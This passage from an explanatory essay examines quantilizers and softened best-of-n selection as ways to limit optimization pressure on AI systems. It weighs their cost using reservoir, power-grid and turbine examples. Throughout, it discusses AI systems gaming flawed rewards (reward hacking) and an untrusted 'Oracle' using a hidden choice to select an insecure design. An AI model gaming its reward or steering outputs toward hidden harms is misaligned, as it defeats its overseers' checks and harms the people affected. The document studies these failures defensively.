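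The commenter adds that even one bit of choice is dangerous if the Oracle can use it to select the insecure database. Another participant answers that two surviving outputs would let the Oracle choose between two random plans, but not decide the one detail that matters. The Oracle has one bit of freedom in both cases, but the random restriction prevents it from choosing which detail that bit controls.

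Engineers can also reduce the generator's freedom by changing the task. A penalty on plan complexity leaves less room for hidden features, since b bits can encode at most 2ᵇ plans. The penalty does not exclude harmful plans that are simple, such as "open every gate." Requiring a standard form, such as fixed rules for how generated code declares its variables, removes choices that serve no legitimate purpose.

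A task with exactly one correct answer leaves an untrusted system nothing to choose between. There is only one way to sort a list of different numbers in ascending order, so the system can give that answer, give a wrong one that a checker rejects, or give none. The reservoir problem can also have a unique answer, because a strictly concave objective has only one maximum on a convex set of schedules. But that answer is the maximizer's schedule, including any harms in it that the specification permits. Uniqueness prevents the generator from adding a purpose of its own, but it doesn't fix gaps in the specification.

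### Recent experiments with softer selection

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists quantilizers and satisficers as ways to limit optimization, on the intuition that finding a reward hack takes more optimization pressure than finding the desired behavior. Anyone with a language model can build a quantilizer by drawing 200 answers, discarding those that fail verification and picking randomly from the top 5 percent of the rest. LessWrong's overview *Quantilization* therefore undersells the design when it calls it "more of a theoretical tool" than something practical to build.

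Most recent work instead softens best-of-n sampling, so that higher-scoring options are more likely to be chosen but the top one is not always selected. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. As the number of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favored candidates whose scores were too optimistic. The paper therefore tested spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates out of 75. Choosing uniformly among all 75 reproduces the original policy, as setting q = 1 does for a quantilizer.

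*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyzes a version that adds random noise to the scores. If the score errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σᵣ, the average error of the answer that ordinary best-of-n selects grows without limit as n increases. With noise of scale σ, it levels off at σᵣ²/σ. If σ is twice σᵣ, this limit is σᵣ/2, but the selected answer outscores an ordinary one only about 64 percent of the time, instead of almost always. Unlike Taylor's bound, this result depends on the distribution of the errors.

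Softer selection still requires someone to choose how soft to make it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that its setting has a hacking threshold, the strength of selection beyond which true reward falls. Its algorithm located the threshold exactly in a toy example with a known true reward. One method it studies, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of samples and keeps the best.

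When there are signs of which scores to distrust, lowering those scores may protect better than randomness alone. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features and lowers an answer's score when the prediction is poor, because the answer is then probably unfamiliar. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter language model, this penalty resisted reward hacking better than either softened best-of-n or best-of-Poisson. The reservoir's operator could likewise lower the scores of schedules unlike any in the records before drawing one at random. Taylor's proof holds for any ranking, so the bound on hidden damage would stay the same.

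## What milder optimization costs in performance

In the earlier example, drawing a schedule at random from the top 5 percent of verified ones earned the reservoir's operator $5.91 million a month on average, about 6 percent less than the $6.3 million maximum. The same rule reduces performance much less in some tasks and makes others impossible. The loss depends on how quickly performance drops as choices move away from the best one, and on how often ordinary choices are acceptable at all.

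### When many options are nearly as good as the best

Performance is almost flat near a smooth maximum. Suppose the turbines lose efficiency above 95 m, and revenue falls by $40,000 times the square of the distance, in metres, from that level. A planned peak half a metre from 95 m loses $10,000, and one 10 cm away loses $400. The operator could accept any planned peak between about 94.4 and 95.6 m by giving up at most 0.2 percent of $6.3 million.

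The same deviations lose more revenue when a constraint is active. If revenue is still rising by $100,000 per metre when the level reaches its limit, stopping half a metre short costs $50,000 and 10 cm short costs $10,000. Milder optimization therefore usually loses less when the best option is not at a limit. It probably also loses little in much everyday work, since the best possible draft of a letter, for example, is hardly better than a good one.

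### When a fraction of a percent is expensive

Electricity grid operators decide each day which power plants will run the next day and how much each will generate. Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren studied this problem in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, using a simplified model of New England's 276 dispatchable generating units. The cheapest schedule cost $8.07 million for the day. Eleven schedules from an older, approximate method cost between 0.53 and 1.82 percent more, or $43,000 to $147,000. Over a year of identical days, the difference would be $16 million to $53 million. Accepting any schedule within 0.05 percent of the cheapest, a strict tolerance for this kind of problem, could still add about $4,000 a day.

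The choice between nearly equal schedules also matters a great deal to the companies that own the plants. In each of the eleven schedules, between 109 and 141 units earned a different surplus than under the cheapest one. Some plants that the cheapest schedule would have left idle ran at a loss. These differences did not reliably shrink as total cost approached the minimum. A grid operator that chose at random among schedules within 1 percent of the minimum would in effect be deciding by lottery which power companies earn more. Extra payments to plants that would otherwise lose money reduce the differences but do not remove them.

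Grid operators already accept schedules that fall short of the optimum. Sioshansi and colleagues report that PJM, a US grid operator, stopped its solver when time ran out or when the remaining gap was small enough. PJM did this to save computing time. Stopping early does not provide a quantilizer's protection, because the solver has still optimized strongly for low cost. A schedule within 1 percent of the optimum can exploit the same gaps in the specification as the optimum.

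### When acceptable solutions are rare

Some tasks are hard because ordinary attempts almost never succeed. Suppose engineers want a turbine that meets an efficiency target, and only one in 10¹² of the designs they would ordinarily produce meets it. A quantilizer that samples from the top 5 percent of these designs would return an acceptable one about once in 50 billion draws. For it to return one reliably, q must be about 10⁻¹².

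When q is this small, the quantilizer's bound offers no protection, because it allows 10¹² times the harm ordinary designs do. If ordinary designs do one cent of hidden damage on average, the bound allows $10 billion.

A verifier that accepts only designs meeting the target applies about 40 bits of optimization pressure by itself, because only one design in 10¹² passes. Choosing uniformly among the designs that pass therefore has the same bound as before, so the verifier does not solve the problem. Choosing from the top 5 percent of the passing designs adds only 4.3 bits, so it makes little difference whether this last step is mild.

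The bound describes the worst case. If hidden damage is unrelated to efficiency, the rare designs are no more dangerous than ordinary ones, but engineers would struggle to show in advance that it is unrelated. To guarantee that the chosen design has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, they would need to know that the chance for an ordinary design is below one in 10¹⁵, and no record could be long enough to establish that. Thompson's tone-detecting circuit is a reason for caution, because the best of the about 200,000 candidates tested in the search relied on physical effects that nobody had modeled.

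### When the specification says everything that matters

Mathematical proof is an exception. Valid proofs of a hard theorem are extremely rare among the texts a mathematician might write, so finding one takes enormous optimization pressure. But if the theorem is correctly stated, a sound checker tests everything the user needs from the output, so picking a random valid proof instead of the shortest would make the user no safer. A cautious user could delete the proof after the checker accepts it and keep only the fact that the theorem is true.

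The exception holds only if the statement matches the intended problem. Aristotle's valid proof of the weakened Erdős problem left the harder question open, and a milder search would not have changed that. The exception also covers only the output. A system could still do harm while searching for proofs, for example by taking over other people's computers to speed up the search.

Strong search can also help verify a policy chosen by a milder method. Ammann wants AI systems to search for certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that establish a property of a controller and are much easier to check than to find. A standard example is a Lyapunov function, which shows that a system settles down by assigning each state a number that falls as the system runs. The reservoir's operator could draw a schedule at random from past ones and then search as hard as possible for a proof that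 it complies. But if the search is also allowed to change the schedule to make the proof easier, it helps select the schedule.

Mild optimization is therefore least useful for tasks that need rare solutions and have incomplete specifications. A turbine design, a new drug or a long-term economic plan may take a lot of searching to find, and nobody can list everything that could go wrong with it.

### Better base distributions

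One reply is to start from a better base distribution. If a skilled team's designs meet the efficiency target once in a hundred attempts, a quantilizer can use a q of about 0.01, and the bound on expected harm falls from 10¹² to 100 times the ordinary harm.

The ordinary harm is now the harm that the team's designs cause, and someone has to measure it. If the team has produced 10,000 designs without an accident, engineers can be 95 percent confident that its accident rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Multiplying that by 100 gives an upper bound of about 3 percent on the chance that the chosen design causes an accident. The true chance may be much lower, but 10,000 designs without an accident are too few to show that.

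If the base distribution comes from a trained AI system, a limit on later selection does not measure how training changed that distribution. If training makes acceptable designs 10¹⁰ times as common, it has already applied most of the optimization pressure, and it may have made some harmful designs more common by the same factor. Wahi points out that training can make a model readily produce behavior that the original model would almost never have produced.

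Training the model cautiously at first may not help either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that more conservative training on fixed data can make reasoning models exploit their rewards more when they later learn from live feedback. In its setup, the later training maximizes the average score from several reward models, and the policy soon produces answers that some of them score too highly. The paper shows that if the damage follows a power law with an exponent above one, each further increase in conservatism does more damage than the last. That result depends on the assumed power law, but it is a reason to test a base model after all its training, not just after the cautious part.

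### Breaking the task into steps

Another reply is to divide a hard task into easier ones. Suppose an acceptable turbine needs twelve independent features, each found in one ordinary design in ten. Only one ordinary design in 10¹² has all twelve, but a quantilizer that selects one feature at a time needs a q of only 0.1 at each step.

If each feature causes damage separately, the total is at most ten times the ordinary amount, far less than 10¹² times. But if the damage comes from an unusual combination of features, the twelve selections can still make that combination 10¹² times as likely. Decomposition protects against such damage only if someone examines the combined result and can recognize the problem.

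The engineers must also know what the steps are and be able to score each one. Someone who already knew the twelve features would have solved much of the design problem. People who do have this knowledge can follow what Farquhar and colleagues recommend for MONA and make each step as large as overseers can still assess accurately.

### When mildness improves the result

So far the objective has been worth maximizing in itself. If it is a poor proxy for what users want, milder optimization can improve true performance. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a question. Two of them are common, each with a probability of 49 percent. Their acceptability to users is 0.9 and 0.6, and their scores are 0.62 and 0.48. The third has a probability of 2 percent and an acceptability of only 0.4, but a spurious feature gives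 it the highest score, 0.64. Applying a quantilizer to these numbers gives:

| Selection | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the base distribution | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Random choice from the top 50% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Always the highest score | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Choosing from the top half instead of maximizing costs 0.02 points of score and more than doubles acceptability.

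Experiments show smaller gains. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, a language model wrote 60,000 answers to one prompt. The researchers set the proxy score equal to the true reward except for the top 5 percent of answers, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. With about 50 or more samples, a well-tuned softened selection yielded roughly 10 percent more true reward than always choosing the highest-scoring answer. A more realistic test used small reward models trained on preferences as proxies, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. In cases where stronger selection eventually lowered the true reward, softened selection could reach the peak true reward and stay there.

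These results depend on good tuning. The tuning method needs a sample of answers with true rewards, which might come from a model too expensive to use every time. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the true reward from best-of-n sampling can change direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It may rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the second case, a mild optimizer can do worse than both a stronger one and no optimization.

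Milder optimization does not help if the proxy favors bad answers from the start. In the same experiments, the unmodified base distribution performed best when the proxy always conflicted with the true reward. In Wahi's example, where a worthless output is common, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would choose that output every time.

Sometimes an alternative to milder optimization is to optimize strongly and then correct the result. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) used an automatic method to rewrite a model's instructions so that it earned more of a flawed reward. This generally increased hacking and lowered the true reward. Another language model, standing in for a human operator, then deleted only the parts of the instructions that described the hack. This edit raised the true reward while lowering the flawed one, but it works only if the hack appears in readable text.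 The reported runs also came from a setup that suggested hacking to the optimizer, so they provide little evidence about how often hacking occurs without encouragement.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that developers need to both limit optimization and improve the reward. Optimizing less does not fix an unreliable reward, and even a better-designed reward can fail when it is optimized too hard.

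### Competition

A user who sees only the score will prefer the stronger optimizer, even if its answers are worse. In the three-answer example, the maximizer scores 0.64 and the milder system 0.62. Users who can judge the answers may choose the milder system, but this does not help when the harm falls on others. If two companies bid to run the dam, the one with the maximizer can promise nearly $400,000 more revenue a month, while the harm falls on the fish, which have no part in the decision.

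Stronger solvers also have legitimate advantages. When Sioshansi and colleagues wrote, several US grid operators had adopted an exact optimization method or planned to. The exact method often came closer to the minimum cost than the approximate method it replaced. It also better represented chains of hydroelectric plants on one river and let operators add new constraints without extensive reprogramming. A stronger solver can therefore make a more complete specification practical, so weaker optimization may not always be safer.

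Dalrymple's original thesis for ARIA listed the objection that "the economy would only adopt mainstream AI instead". Dalrymple planned to answer it by getting an organization to use a safeguarded system in production. Ammann has kept this part of the programme, but it now starts with cybersecurity and leaves physical control systems for later.

The thesis also gave a benchmark for how much performance a system may give up for safety. The aim was to show that systems with quantitative guarantees could end the period of acute AI risk within 15 years and capture more than 5 percent of unconstrained AI's potential value along the way. In the thesis's model, two rival powers each choose between using superhuman AI only inside such systems and using it without restriction. The thesis put the perceived figures at the time at 30 years and 3 percent, at which neither side would want an agreement.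 After a successful programme, it expected the perceived figures to be 13 years and 6 percent, and the actual figures to be 10 years and 17 to 20 percent. Each side would then prefer to cooperate if it expected the other to do the same.

Such a low percentage can be enough because the restrictions in the model are temporary. With future income discounted at 5.33 percent a year, a 10-year restriction that captures 17 percent of the value while it lasts still leaves about 66 percent of the total. About 60 of those points come from income after the restriction ends. If the restriction were permanent, only 17 percent would remain.

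By this standard, mild optimization is acceptable for the dam, which keeps 94 percent of its maximum revenue, but it would not be for the turbine, because a quantilizer with a useful bound would almost never produce a working design. The benchmark assumes that rivals can reach an agreement. Ammann now considers that less likely, and her revised thesis no longer includes the 5 percent figure. Without an agreement or a regulation that binds every bidder, an operator who gives up 6 percent of revenue could lose the dam to one who does not.
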